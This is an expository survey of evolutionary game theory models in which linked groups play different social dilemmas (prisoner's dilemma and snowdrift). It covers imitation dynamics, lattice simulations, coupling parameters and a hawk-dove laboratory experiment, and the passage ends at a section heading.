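# Evolution of cooperation when linked groups play different games

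## The two games, how strategies spread, and what can link two groups

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread through a population when each behaviour's success depends on what others do. John Maynard Smith and George Price founded it in 1973 with an analysis of contests between animals. Economists, sociologists and physicists have since taken it up. One of its standing problems is why individuals keep helping others at a loss to themselves when those who accept help and give none do better.

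In most models of cooperation, everyone plays the same game. In a smaller family of models, some players face one social dilemma, others face a milder or harsher one, and the two sets affect each other. A model is a multigame if different players, or the same players at different times, use different payoff tables. A group (or subpopulation) means all the players who use the same table, whether they are separate from the other players or scattered among them. A single number, the coupling parameter, usually sets how strongly one group affects the other. Santos, Dorogovtsev and Mendes (2014), in *Biased imitation in coupled evolutionary games in interdependent networks*, give the example of two companies with different codes of conduct whose employees do business with each other. An employee can pick up a way of working from an acquaintance in the other company, and colleagues can then copy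 it.

### Two dilemmas that differ in one payoff

Two players meet, and each either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each earns the reward R; if both defect, each earns the punishment P. If only one cooperates, the defector earns the temptation T and the cooperator earns the sucker's payoff S.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. Suppose two colleagues can each spend an hour checking the other's report. The colleague whose report is checked gains 1.5, and the one who checks it loses 0.5. If both check, each gains 1. If only one does, that one loses 0.5 and the other gains 1.5. Each is better off by 0.5 refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and get 0. *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games* (Donahue, Hauser and colleagues, 2020) uses dilemmas of this kind, called donation games, in which a cooperator gives up some payoff to provide the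 other player with a larger benefit.

In the snowdrift game the last two payoffs change places, giving T > R > S > P. *Cooperative Behavior in a Model of Evolutionary Snowdrift Games with N-person Interactions* (2008) gives the usual story, in which a snowdrift blocks two drivers' way home. Suppose getting home is worth 1.5 to each driver and clearing the road takes labour worth 1, which they split equally if both dig. If both dig, each earns 1. If only one digs, the digger earns 0.5 and the other earns 1.5. If neither digs, both earn 0. A driver whose partner will not dig therefore does better by digging. Biologists call the same game hawk–dove, and others call it chicken.

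With R = 1 and P = 0, which is the convention in this literature, one payoff separates the two games. Write σ for its size:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects (prisoner's dilemma) | Partner defects (snowdrift game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −σ | +σ |
| Player defects | T | 0 | 0 |

T usually ranges from 1 to 2 and σ from 0 to 1. The examples of the colleagues and the drivers both use T = 1.5 and σ = 0.5. Santos et al. say that giving the two games the same T and opposite values of S is a convenience. They checked other pairings in their equations and found the same qualitative results.

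When players from different groups meet, each receives the payoff in its own group's table. A cooperator from the prisoner's dilemma group loses 0.5 against a snowdrift defector, whereas a snowdrift cooperator gains 0.5 against a defector from the prisoner's dilemma group. The defector gains 1.5 in both cases. *Different perceptions of social dilemmas* (Wang, Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) gives the example of two drivers who meet in a narrow street, one in a cheap old car and the other in an expensive new one. Both face the same situation, but the driver of the new car has more to lose from a collision.

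Setting σ = 0 gives the weak prisoner's dilemma, the borderline between the two games, where S = P = 0 and T is above 1. Many simulation studies use it because only T is left to vary. Using it in place of the strict prisoner's dilemma is slightly risky, since the weak form can have properties that the strict form lacks, according to *Different reactions to adverse neighborhoods in games of cooperation* (2012).

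The share of cooperators is also an imperfect measure of how well a group is doing. If T + σ is above 2 in the snowdrift game, a pair earns more in total when only one player cooperates than when both do, so full cooperation is not the best outcome for the group. Most results in this field are nevertheless shares of cooperators.

### The replicator equation

Take a population so large that chance averages out, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Theorists call such a population well-mixed. Let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator then earns f_C = x + (1 − x)S on average, and a defector earns f_D = xT. The replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978, ties the growth of cooperation to the gap between these two averages:

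dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

The factor x(1 − x) is zero once either strategy has disappeared, because players in this model never adopt a strategy that no one else is using.

Put T = 1.5 and σ = 0.5 into the prisoner's dilemma. The gap is −(T − 1)x − σ(1 − x), which comes to −0.5x − 0.5(1 − x), or simply −0.5. Cooperators trail defectors by 0.5 at every x. Starting from an even split, their share is down to 0.7% after ten units of time and it keeps falling. (The gap is constant only because T − 1 happens to equal σ here. With other values it varies with x, but it stays negative.)

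In the snowdrift game the sign of σ flips and the gap becomes −0.5x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5 − x. Cooperators do better than defectors when they are in the minority and worse when they are in the majority, so the population settles where the gap closes:

x* = σ/(T − 1 + σ) = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5

Everyone earns 0.75 at that point but would earn 1 if all cooperated, so the dilemma remains, in a milder form.

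The weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5 has a gap of −0.5x, which shrinks as cooperators become rare. Cooperators still die out, but slowly, and they make up about 18% of the population after the same ten units of time. A small push from outside can therefore matter much more here than in the strict game.

### Copying a neighbour

Simulations replace the equation with single acts of copying. Nearly all the models of linked games use some version of the Fermi rule, which borrows its formula from physics. A player compares its earnings with those of one other player and takes over that player's strategy with probability

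1/(1 + exp(−β × payoff advantage))

where the advantage is the other player's earnings minus its own. The number β is the strength of selection. Some authors quote its inverse, the noise K = 1/β. Suppose the other player is ahead by 0.5. With β = 1, the value in Santos and colleagues, the player copies 62% of the time. With K = 0.1, the value in Wang and colleagues, the figure is 99.3%. Players sometimes copy someone who earns less than they do, 38% of the time in the first case and 0.7% in the second if the shortfall is again 0.5. Earnings usually add up over all of a player's encounters, though, so a lead of 0.5 per encounter becomes a lead of 2 for somebody with four neighbours, and even β = 1 then gives 88%. The same β can mean weak selection in one model and fairly strong selection in another.

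In a well-mixed population whose members copy only within their own group, the Fermi rule changes the speed of evolution but not the resting points. Santos and colleagues show that the rule replaces the difference f_C − f_D in the replicator equation with tanh(β(f_C − f_D)/2), which is zero exactly where the difference is zero.

The rule matters more when players have fixed neighbours. The standard setting is a square lattice, a grid with one player on each site. Each player plays only the four nearest neighbours, and opposite edges join up so that nobody is at a border. The procedure in Wang and colleagues is typical. The computer assigns cooperation or defection to each player at random, with equal chances. It then picks a random player and one of that player's neighbours, adds up what each of the two earns against all four of their own neighbours, and applies the Fermi rule. Repeating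 this as many times as there are players makes one Monte Carlo step, so each player gets one chance per step to change strategy on average. Their populations had about 10,000 players, or more near the point where cooperators die out. Runs lasted up to 200,000 steps, and results were averaged over 200 runs.

### Network reciprocity

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May found that cooperators could survive the prisoner's dilemma on such a lattice by forming clusters. In this mechanism, called network reciprocity, cooperators in a cluster mostly meet each other, so they collect R often enough to make up for what they lose at the edge.

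At T = 1.5 and σ = 0.5, copying favours cooperation along a straight border between a block of cooperators and the surrounding defectors. A border cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour, so it earns 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, while the defector opposite has only one cooperating neighbour and earns 1.5. At the corner of the block, copying favours defection, because the corner cooperator has two defecting neighbours and earns 1, against 1.5 for each of those defectors. A lone defector inside the block earns 6, far more than any cooperator can. Noise keeps producing corners and holes, so the outcome depends on the shapes of the clusters, and cooperators on a single-game lattice die out at a temptation much lower than 1.5.

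Clusters matter less in the snowdrift game. A cooperator alone among defectors earns 4 × 0.5 = 2, and its neighbours earn 1.5 each, so it can do well without other cooperators nearby. Perc and Grigolini (2013) point out in *Collective behavior and evolutionary games* that spatial structure may even reduce cooperation in this game. Network reciprocity is well established in simulated populations, but the evidence for it in people is much weaker. Perc and Grigolini mention large experiments with human players in which it failed to account for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and others in which people cooperated more when the network itself could change.

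### Where the idea of several games came from

In the first models with more than one game, every player took part in all of them. *Evolutionary and Dynamic stability in Symmetric Evolutionary Games with Two Independent Decisions* (Cressman, Gaunersdorfer and Wen, 2000) analyses players who make two separate decisions. If each game has only two strategies, both games end up where they would have if played alone. *Evolutionary dynamics of complex multiple games* (Venkateswaran and Gokhale, 2019) adds that the games also follow the same path as they would alone if players' strategies in the two games are statistically independent at the start.

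With more strategies, it is impossible to predict the outcome of one game without knowing the others. Hashimoto (2006) showed this in *Unpredictability induced by unfocused games in evolutionary game dynamics* by adding up each player's payoffs from several games. Even if a game has an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that rare deviants cannot displace, the population may not settle on it when other games are played alongside.

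The word "multigame" comes from Hashimoto's work but is now used in a broader sense. Hashimoto (2013), in *Multigame Effect in Finite Populations Induces Strategy Linkage Between Two Games*, defines it as a situation in which players play several games simultaneously. Amaral, Wardil and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary mixed games in structured populations*, credit Hashimoto with the broader sense, in which different players in a population may use different payoff tables at different times.

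In 2013, Lucas Wardil and Jafferson da Silva instead used a "mixed game", in which each encounter is randomly assigned one of two games. Both players then use the same payoff table, so neither has a built-in advantage. Amaral, Wardil and da Silva (2015), in *Cooperation in two-dimensional mixed-games*, stress that this differs from giving each player a separate table, because only then can a snowdrift cooperator face a defector who uses a different payoff table for the same encounter.

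Work on lattices and networks came later. In 2014, Wang and colleagues studied multigames on a lattice and wrote that others had studied them only in well-mixed populations. In the same year, Santos and colleagues linked two networks, one playing the prisoner's dilemma and the other the snowdrift game. As far as they knew, all earlier work on linked networks had used the same game in every network.

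### Five kinds of link

Two groups can affect each other through encounters. Let κ be the share of a player's encounters that are with the other group. If the shares of cooperators in the groups are x₁ and x₂, a player in group 1 meets a cooperator with probability (1 − κ)x₁ + κx₂. This probability replaces x in the two average payoffs. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium selection with coupled populations in hawk–dove games*, use κ to cover the range from a population that plays only within itself to two populations that play only against each other. Encounters with the other group change a strategy's payoff but do not by themselves spread strategies from one group to the other.

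Copying between groups lets strategies spread from one group to the other. In the model of Santos and colleagues, a player revising its strategy chooses a neighbour from its own group with probability p and one from the other group with probability 1 − p, then applies the Fermi rule. The scale of p runs in the opposite direction to that of κ, so p = 1 means no copying between groups and lower values mean more. A prisoner's dilemma player can therefore copy a snowdrift cooperator whose earnings came from a more favourable payoff table, because the rule compares payoffs without adjusting for the difference between the games.

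A third kind of link joins only earnings, while players still meet and copy others only within their own network. Each player has a partner in the other network, whose earnings count towards the player's success with a weight α. Strategies cannot spread between the networks, but a player whose partner earns a lot is more likely to be copied. *Interdependent network reciprocity in evolutionary games* (2013), by Zhen Wang, Attila Szolnoki and Matjaž Perc, uses a fuller version in which success is a weighted sum of the player's own earnings, the average earnings of its neighbours, and an average from the other network. *Optimal interdependence between networks for the evolution of cooperation* (2013), by the same three researchers, joins the earnings of selected players only, so the number of linked players matters as well as the weight.

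The link can also run between a player and its immediate surroundings. Sun, de Miguel-Arribas and colleagues (2025), in *Co-evolution of cooperation and resource allocation*, scatter prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift players over one lattice and compare each player's earnings with the average of its four neighbours. A player who earns at least the average keeps its own figure. For a player who earns less,

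success = (1 − μ) × own earnings + μ × neighbours' average

With μ = 0.2, a player who earns 1 among neighbours who average 3 counts as having earned 1.4, while one who earns 3 among neighbours who average 1 still counts as having earned 3. The adjustment can raise a player's earnings but never lower them, and it does not depend on which group the neighbours belong to.

Finally, the same players can play both games, as in Cressman's and Hashimoto's models. The only link may then be that each player's payoffs from the two games are added together. In repeated play, a player can also respond in one game to what happened in the other, for instance by refusing to help on one project after a partner shirked on another. Donahue and colleagues compare players who can do this with players who must treat each game separately. This link is a difference in which strategies players can use, and no single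 number measures it.

Several of these papers use the word "coupling", and it names a different quantity each time:

| Parameter | Link absent at | What a value of 0.5 means |
|---|---|---|
| κ | 0 | Half of a player's encounters are with the other group |
| p | 1 | Half of all attempts at copying look to the other group |
| α | 0 | A partner's earnings in the other network enter with a weight of one half |
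| μ | 0 | A player who earns less than its neighbours' average makes up half the difference |

A κ of 0.5 between groups of equal size means that encounters ignore group membership, while a μ of 0.5 concerns only the players who are doing worse than those around them. So if cooperation peaks at some value of one parameter, we can't infer where it would peak on the scale of another. The same letter can also stand for different quantities. In the formula with three terms, Wang, Szolnoki and Perc use α for neighbours in the player's own network and β for the other network, while *Social dilemma alleviated by sharing the gains with immediate neighbors* (Wu and Yang, 2014) uses α for the fraction of earnings that players on a single network give to their neighbours.

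Switching off the named link does not always separate the groups. In the networks of Santos and colleagues, each player has four neighbours in its own group and one in the other, so one encounter in five is still between groups at p = 1. In their well-mixed version, about half of encounters are. On the lattice of Sun and colleagues, players still play and exchange strategies with neighbours from both groups when μ = 0.

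## Mixing two games in one population

The simplest way to combine two games is to put the players of both in one population. Players meet and copy whoever is nearby, regardless of which game either plays, so there is no coupling parameter to adjust. Models instead vary the share of players or encounters that use each game, and how much the two games differ. Players are assigned a game at random, either once at the start or again at every encounter, and never switch games because of how well they are doing.

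In a large well-mixed population where the game is redrawn at every encounter, a mixture of two games behaves exactly like the average game. On lattices and networks, this tends to hold only while the two games are similar. When they differ more, the mixture usually supports more cooperation than the average game does.

### Averaging in a well-mixed population

Suppose each encounter is a snowdrift game with probability w and a prisoner's dilemma otherwise, and that both games have the same T and σ. They then differ only in what a cooperator earns against a defector, which is +σ with probability w and −σ with probability 1 − w. On average that comes to (2w − 1)σ, so the average payoffs are

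f_C = x + (1 − x)(2w − 1)σ and f_D = xT

These are the payoffs of a single game with S = (2w − 1)σ. The two games are equivalent to one because average payoffs are linear in the entries of the payoff table, so averaging the entries first gives the same number as averaging the earnings afterwards. In a very large population, each player also has so many encounters that luck in the draw averages out.

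If both games are equally likely, S is zero and everyone is in effect playing the weak prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators die out at any T above 1, even though half of all encounters are snowdrift games. If w rises to 0.75, with T = 1.5 and σ = 0.5, S becomes 0.25. Cooperators then settle at a third of the population, 0.25/(0.5 + 0.25), compared with half when every encounter is a snowdrift game.

In 2015, Amaral and colleagues gave a more general proof, which follows the probability of every possible arrangement of strategies and averages over the games. The proof requires that the games be statistically independent of the players' strategies and that the probability of copying be a linear function of payoffs. In *Heterogeneity in evolutionary games* (2020), Amaral and Javarone extended the result from two games to payoffs that vary randomly around a fixed average.

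The Fermi rule is nonlinear, so when random differences in payoff do not cancel out, they can change how often a strategy is copied even if average payoffs stay the same. If a cooperator always earns 0.5 less than a neighbouring defector and K = 0.1, the defector copies the cooperator 0.7% of the time. If the shortfall is instead 0 half the time and 1 the other half, its average is still 0.5, but the defector copies the cooperator about 25% of the time: half the time when the shortfall is 0 and almost never when it is 1. The cooperator is then about 37 times as likely to pass on its strategy. Amaral and Javarone found that random payoffs raised cooperation slightly even in their well-mixed simulations.

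When selection is weak, the Fermi curve is nearly straight over the payoffs that occur, and averaging is a good approximation on networks too. McAvoy and Hauert (2015), in *Asymmetric evolutionary games*, proved this for large networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours and the game depends on a player's location. Pi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations*, let the game between each pair of neighbours change over time. They found that when each player has k neighbours, a lone cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a lone defector is to take over a population of cooperators if the average of T − 1 − S is below 2/(k − 1). For four neighbours and an equal mixture of the two games, this condition holds when T is below about 1.67, whatever the value of σ.

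The figure of 1.67 holds only for very weak selection, and for a rule under which neighbours compete to fill the place of a player who dies. Under the Fermi rule with K = 0.1, cooperators on a square lattice die out at about T = 1.04 in the same average game. Most of the simulations below use selection of roughly that strength, far outside the range of the theorems. (Players who keep one game for good are a separate problem even without a network, because the two groups can then come to differ in how much they cooperate.)

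### Adding free space and mutation

A well-mixed population playing two games can produce outcomes that its average game would not predict if the model includes other features. In *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of multigames with mutations*, Roy, Nag Chowdhury and colleagues (2022) added births, deaths, empty space and mutation, and reported widespread coexistence of cooperators and defectors. It is not immediately clear which of these additions is responsible.

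In their model, each player plays the prisoner's dilemma with probability q and the snowdrift game otherwise. The games differ in the payoff for mutual defection (P) instead of the payoff for being exploited (S), which is 0 in both. P is +η in the prisoner's dilemma and −η in the snowdrift game, so it averages (2q − 1)η. Each strategy's birth rate is its average payoff multiplied by the share of space that is empty, and all players die at the same rate. Empty space can also add a bonus to each strategy's payoff, and this bonus can differ between cooperators and defectors.

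Without bonuses or mutation, the averaging argument still decides the balance between the strategies. Empty space multiplies both birth rates by the same factor, so it affects how fast the balance shifts but not where it comes to rest. If x and y are the densities of cooperators and defectors, they can coexist only where their payoffs are equal:

x = Tx + (2q − 1)ηy

Since T is above 1, this requires q < 1/2, which makes the average game a snowdrift game. With T = 1.1, η = 0.85 and q = 0.3, cooperators make up 77% of the living players, the same share as in that average game without ecology. A high death rate can wipe out the whole population, but it does not change this share. When q is above 1/2, either only defectors survive or no one does.

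Cooperators do better than this only because of the bonuses. In many of Roy and colleagues' runs, the bonus was 0.75 for cooperators and 0.25 for defectors, each multiplied by the share of empty space. This gives cooperators a direct advantage whichever game people play, and under some conditions it eliminated defectors. Equal bonuses would cancel out when the two payoffs are compared. A large enough bonus for defectors could eliminate cooperators instead.

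Mutation turns cooperators into defectors and defectors into cooperators at the same rate, so the two strategies either both survive or die out together. This does not favour cooperation. In one example, there were no defectors without mutation, and raising the mutation rate reduced the number of cooperators until the two strategies were almost equally common.

### Fixed games on a lattice

On a square lattice a player has only four neighbours, so random differences among them do not average out, and the games of particular neighbours matter. Wang and colleagues started from the weak prisoner's dilemma and chose a share of the players at random. Half of these players got S = +σ and the other half S = −σ, while everybody else kept S = 0. Each player kept the same payoff table throughout. Because the average of S is zero, any departure from the uniform weak game must come from the differences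 between players.

At T = 1.1, cooperation rose steadily both with the share of players who had a nonzero S and with σ. The effect was strongest when every player had a nonzero S. In that case, larger values of σ let cooperators survive at higher temptations, and a large enough σ let them survive across the whole range of T. Average earnings also rose, which doesn't always happen when cooperation increases, because some ways of promoting it, such as punishment, can lower earnings by as much as they raise them.

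Wang and colleagues then looked at the groups separately, with σ = 0.2 and no players at S = 0. As expected, snowdrift players cooperated more than prisoner's dilemma players. But even the prisoner's dilemma players cooperated much more than players in the uniform weak game, although they received a lower payoff when exploited. Their extra cooperation must therefore come from having snowdrift players as neighbours.

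For example, suppose T = 1.5 and σ = 0.5, and a cooperator has one cooperating neighbour and three defecting ones. If those defectors have no other cooperators around them, each earns 1.5.

| The cooperator's game | Its earnings | Chance that it copies a defecting neighbour, if it compares itself with one (K = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 99.3% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.5 | almost 100% |
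| Snowdrift game | 2.5 | less than 0.01% |

Losing σ does a prisoner's dilemma player little harm here, because a cooperator in this position would almost certainly have switched to defection anyway. Gaining σ, however, reverses the outcome for a snowdrift player. A mixture that is neutral on average therefore strongly favours cooperators in the places where they are losing.

Being copied adds to the snowdrift cooperator's advantage. When a defecting neighbour copies it, the cooperator earns 1 from the encounter instead of 0.5, which makes others more likely to copy it too. A successful defector, by contrast, loses 1.5 for every cooperating neighbour that switches to defection. Snowdrift cooperators can therefore become lasting leaders whom prisoner's dilemma players copy. These followers remain vulnerable to defectors, but if they switch to defection, they can copy the leader again.

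To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues counted how often players copied someone from the other group. Prisoner's dilemma players copied snowdrift players more often than the reverse, and cooperation exceeded its level in the uniform weak game only where this difference was substantial. The count combines copying of cooperation and copying of defection, so it is indirect evidence. But together with the higher level of cooperation among snowdrift players, it fits the explanation well.

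A few leaders can be enough. In another test, Wang and colleagues used a scale-free network, in which a few players, the hubs, have far more neighbours than the rest. They divided each player's earnings by its number of neighbours, which removes most of the advantage that hubs usually give to cooperation. Hubs making up 2% of the population received S = +σ, and everyone else received S = −0.0204σ to keep the average at zero. At σ = 0.8, the other 98% lost only about 0.016 when they cooperated with a defector. Cooperators survived over almost the entire range of T.

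This mixture is less neutral than the one on the lattice. S averages zero over players, but hubs take part in many more encounters, and more players can imitate them. The test shows how much influence a few well-placed snowdrift players can have, but part of the gain may come from giving the favourable payoff to the most influential players. The lattice result does not have this problem, and Wang and colleagues found the same qualitative effect on random networks where every player has the same number of neighbours.

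### Redrawing the game at every encounter

If leaders matter because they last, then redrawing the games at each encounter should weaken the effect. Wang and colleagues tested this on the lattice by having every player use +σ or −σ with equal probability each time. Cooperators still survived at higher temptations than in the average game, but the improvement was smaller than with fixed games.

Amaral and colleagues argued instead in 2015 that their own mixtures stayed closer to the average game than those with fixed groups because both players in an encounter share a payoff table. But sharing a table cannot matter when the two games have the same T. The value of S affects only a cooperator facing a defector, and the defector earns T under either table, so whether the defector's table has +σ or −σ changes nobody's earnings. In such mixtures, how long a player keeps its game matters more.

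In 2016, Amaral and colleagues tested mixtures with redrawn games under a wider range of conditions. They used populations of 10,000 players on square lattices, random networks and scale-free networks, with K = 0.3. Players updated their strategies all at once in some runs and one at a time in others. On the networks, they tried both total earnings and earnings per neighbour. They measured how far each game's S lay from the average S. This distance equals σ when the average game is the weak prisoner's dilemma.

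When this distance was below about 0.2, the mixture had the same share of cooperators as the average game in all these settings. The network and the updating method greatly changed the level of cooperation, but by the same amount for the mixture and the average game. The games need not be of the same type. In a 2015 lattice simulation, Amaral and colleagues mixed a snowdrift game with a nearby stag hunt, a game with R > T > P > S in which the best reply is to do what the partner does. The average of the two was a prisoner's dilemma, and the mixture behaved like one.

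At larger distances, the mixture produced more cooperation than the average game, but the gain depended heavily on T and on the network. On scale-free networks, the gain reached 0.15 at T = 1.45 when earnings were per neighbour and players updated one at a time. On random networks, it came close to 0.3 at some values of T. On the lattice at T = 1.04, with all players updating at once, cooperators died out in the average game but survived in the mixture at some distances between 0.2 and 0.6.

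The limit of 0.2 does not hold in general. Amaral and Javarone (2020), in *Strategy equilibrium in dilemma games with off-diagonal payoff perturbations*, added a small random amount to T and to S at every encounter, on a lattice where players updated one at a time with K = 0.1. At T = 1.04, where cooperators die out if payoffs are constant, variations of at most 0.05 in either direction were enough for them to survive. With variations of up to 0.2, cooperators made up as much as 40% of the population. Averaging fails first near the extinction threshold because a slight advantage there determines whether cooperators survive.

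Chance can produce leaders even when games change at every encounter. In the 2016 simulations, players used both games equally often in the long run, but by chance some played the snowdrift game more often in a given step. Those players were more likely to be cooperators, and one such cooperator could start a small cluster that then supported itself. A run of prisoner's dilemmas does not help a cluster of defectors grow in the same way, because the game penalises exploited cooperators but gives no extra payoff to two defectors who meet.

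Amaral and Javarone also tested whether random payoffs act only as extra copying noise. At T = 1.04, a moderate increase in the copying noise K can itself help cooperators, while too much makes copying random. Varying the payoffs raised cooperation further at every K they tried, so the two effects are at least partly separate.

Below T = 1, however, random variations in T and S slightly reduced cooperation. With S = 0, the average game is then no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperators usually win. The calculation for the lattice applies in reverse here, because a cooperator who was already going to win gains little from a better payoff but may lose because of a worse one. Variation in payoffs tends to help whichever strategy is close to dying out, which is usually cooperation in the social dilemmas that interest most researchers.

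### Payoff differences within a single game

If differences between players are what matter, a second game should be unnecessary. Perc and Szolnoki showed this in *Social diversity and promotion of cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2007), some years before the work on mixtures. Everyone on their lattice played the weak prisoner's dilemma, but for different stakes. Each player received a permanent random factor, and in each encounter the lower of the two players' factors multiplied both payoffs, so the ranking of the payoffs stayed the same for everyone.

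Without such differences cooperators died out at T = 1.01. At the largest differences the model allowed, the extinction threshold depended on how the factors were distributed:

| Distribution of stakes | Extinction threshold |
|---|---|
| Everyone equal | 1.01 |
| Uniform | 1.20 |
| Exponential | 1.28 |
| Power law (a few players with very high stakes) | 1.34 |

The explanation resembles the one for mixed games. A cooperator with high stakes gains followers and benefits from their cooperation, while a defector with high stakes turns its neighbours into defectors and then has nobody to exploit. *Social diversity promotes cooperation in spatial multigames* (2017) combines unequal stakes with mixed games. When some players faced the prisoner's dilemma and the rest the snowdrift game, unequal stakes raised cooperation further, and a power law again worked best. Mixing games is therefore one of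 several ways to make players unequal, and much of its effect on cooperation does not depend on the second game being a snowdrift game.

The location of the advantaged players also matters. In Perc and Szolnoki's model, the benefit shrank quickly when players with similar stakes lived close together and almost disappeared when these clusters were large. A high-ranking defector surrounded by low-ranking followers soon has no one left to exploit, but one with other high-ranking players nearby can survive by exploiting them.

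Kargaran, Kaveh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Predicting success of cooperators across arbitrary heterogeneous environmental landscapes*, found the opposite pattern. In their model, cooperators at rich sites give their neighbours a larger benefit than cooperators at poor sites do. A single cooperator's chance of taking over the population rose by up to about 8% on a ring and 4% on a lattice when rich and poor sites were separated into large regions, and fell by about 5% when they alternated in a chessboard pattern. The ratio of benefit to cost at which selection begins to favour cooperation hardly changed.

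These results are compatible because the models differ in several ways. In Kargaran and colleagues' model, rich sites affect what a cooperator gives, whereas high stakes affect everything that both players earn. Their model also has weak selection, which is why the changes are small and the threshold stays at the value for the average game. But there is no general rule that scattering the advantaged players is better than grouping them. In a mixture of two games, the usual random arrangement may partly explain the result.

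How players revise their strategies can matter even more. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) argues that inequality among players does not always help cooperation, and that copying a successful neighbour suits unequal populations less well than having each player consider what another strategy would earn them. A prisoner's dilemma player who copies a successful snowdrift cooperator makes the mistake of adopting a strategy that succeeded under different payoffs.

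Amaral and Javarone tried a rule that avoids the mistake by having players compare their earnings with what they would have earned by switching strategy. Random payoffs still raised cooperation when T was above 1, but in their model everyone faces the same game on average. If each player always plays the same game, those in the prisoner's dilemma always earn more by defecting. Under this rule, nearly all of them would defect when noise is low, and the gain that Wang and colleagues found in that group would disappear.

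## Linking groups through who meets whom

In the simplest link between two groups, players copy only members of their own group, but a share κ of their encounters is with members of the other group. This link can push the groups towards opposite strategies even if both play the same game and start out almost alike.

### One game in both groups

Benndorf and colleagues analysed this link for hawk–dove, another name for the snowdrift game, in which hawks defect and doves cooperate. In their laboratory version, two doves earn 9 each and two hawks earn nothing. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk earns 15 and the dove 3. (Dividing the payoffs by 9 gives R = 1, P = 0, T ≈ 1.67 and σ ≈ 0.33.) In a single population, the share of hawks settles at h* = 2/3, where both strategies earn 5 on average.

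Suppose two groups of equal size have hawk shares h₁ and h₂. A player in group 1 meets a hawk with probability (1 − κ)h₁ + κh₂. Hawks do better than doves in group 1 if this probability is below h*, and worse if it is above. The same holds in group 2 with h₁ and h₂ swapped. If both hawk shares equal h*, every player meets a hawk with probability h* for any κ, so hawks and doves do equally well in both groups.

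That balance is not always stable. Suppose group 1 gains a few hawks by chance, so that its share rises by ε, while the share in group 2 falls by ε. Players in group 1 now meet hawks with probability

h* + (1 − κ)ε − κε = h* + (1 − 2κ)ε

If κ is below 1/2, the share of hawks that players in group 1 meet is above h*. Hawks in group 1 then earn less than doves, and the difference between the groups closes again. If κ is above 1/2, players in group 1 meet fewer hawks than before, even though their own group has more, because most of their encounters are with group 2, which has lost some. Hawks then earn more than doves in group 1 and less than doves in group 2, so the groups move further apart until one of them has only hawks or only doves.

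With h* = 2/3, the more hawkish group has less far to go and reaches 100% hawks first. The other group then settles where its own members meet hawks with probability h*:

(1 − κ)h₂ + κ = h*, so h₂ = (h* − κ)/(1 − κ)

At κ = 0.6 this gives one-sixth hawks. Members of the all-hawk group meet hawks only half the time, so they do best to stay hawks. As κ rises further, h₂ falls, and it reaches zero at κ = h*. If h* is below 1/2, the more dovish group becomes pure first, and the other follows at κ = 1 − h*. The general result has three ranges:

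| Value of κ | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Both groups mix, with a share h* of hawks in each |
| From 1/2 to the larger of h* and 1 − h* | One group is pure and the other mixes |
| Above that | One group is all hawks and the other all doves |

The middle range disappears when h* = 1/2, as in the snowdrift game with T = 1.5 and σ = 0.5. At κ = 1/2, encounters ignore group membership, so only the average share of hawks matters and any split with the right average is an equilibrium. The shares change abruptly at this point. In the laboratory game, they go from two-thirds hawks in each group to 100% in one and one-third in the other. The starting shares determine which group becomes all hawks.

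Separation also changes how much everyone earns. These are the values for the laboratory game:

| κ | Hawks in the two groups | Mean earnings in the two groups | Mean over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 67% and 67% | 5 and 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 100% and 17% | 7.5 and 5 | 6.25 |
| 0.8 | 100% and 0% | 12 and 4.2 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 100% and 0% | 15 and 3 | 9 |

At κ = 0.6 the hawk group gains and the second group loses nothing, because the second group's members still meet hawks two-thirds of the time. Once κ passes 2/3, the doves earn less than they would have in isolation. The overall share of doves rises from a third to a half, but this increase occurs only in games with many hawks. Where h* is below 1/2, doves start in the majority, and full separation reduces their share to a half.

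### Hawks and doves in the laboratory

In April and May 2015, Benndorf and colleagues ran six sessions in Düsseldorf, each with 24 participants in two groups of 12. All 144 participants played under six values of κ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, in an order that varied between sessions. Each treatment lasted 210 seconds and began with newly drawn groups and random starting strategies. Participants could switch between hawk and dove at any time, and their earnings accumulated continuously. At the end, a die roll determined which treatment counted for payment.

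The screen showed the share of hawks in each group and the player's own earnings, both updated immediately. It also showed a payoff table for each group, already multiplied by 1 − κ or κ, but not κ itself. Continuous time suits the theory better than rounds in which everyone chooses simultaneously, because the equations assume that people revise their strategies at different times. The replicator equation usually describes copying, but the stability argument requires only that the strategy with the higher payoff spreads within each group, so it also applies to participants who work out for themselves which strategy earns more.

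The main measure, separation, was the share of hawks in the more hawkish group minus the share in the other group over the last 60 seconds.

| κ | Predicted separation | Observed separation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 to 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.31, 0.37 and 0.65 in three sessions, around 0.15 in the other three |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.70 to 0.95 in five sessions, 0.45 in the sixth |
| 1 | 1 | 0.93 on average |

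The groups stayed together and split roughly where the theory predicted. Separation was greater at 0.6 than at 0.4, and greater at 0.8 than at 0.6 (p = 0.031 for each comparison). That is the lowest p-value this test can give with six sessions, and it occurs only when separation increases in every session, as predicted.

Some results also clearly departed from the predictions. In the range where both groups mix, only 58% of choices were hawk, instead of the predicted 67%. At κ = 0.6, the groups hardly separated in half the sessions. When groups did separate, the hawkish group came closer to all hawk than the dovish group did to all dove. At κ = 1, the hawkish group was over 99% hawk in five of six sessions, while every dovish group still had some hawks.

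### Why separation was incomplete

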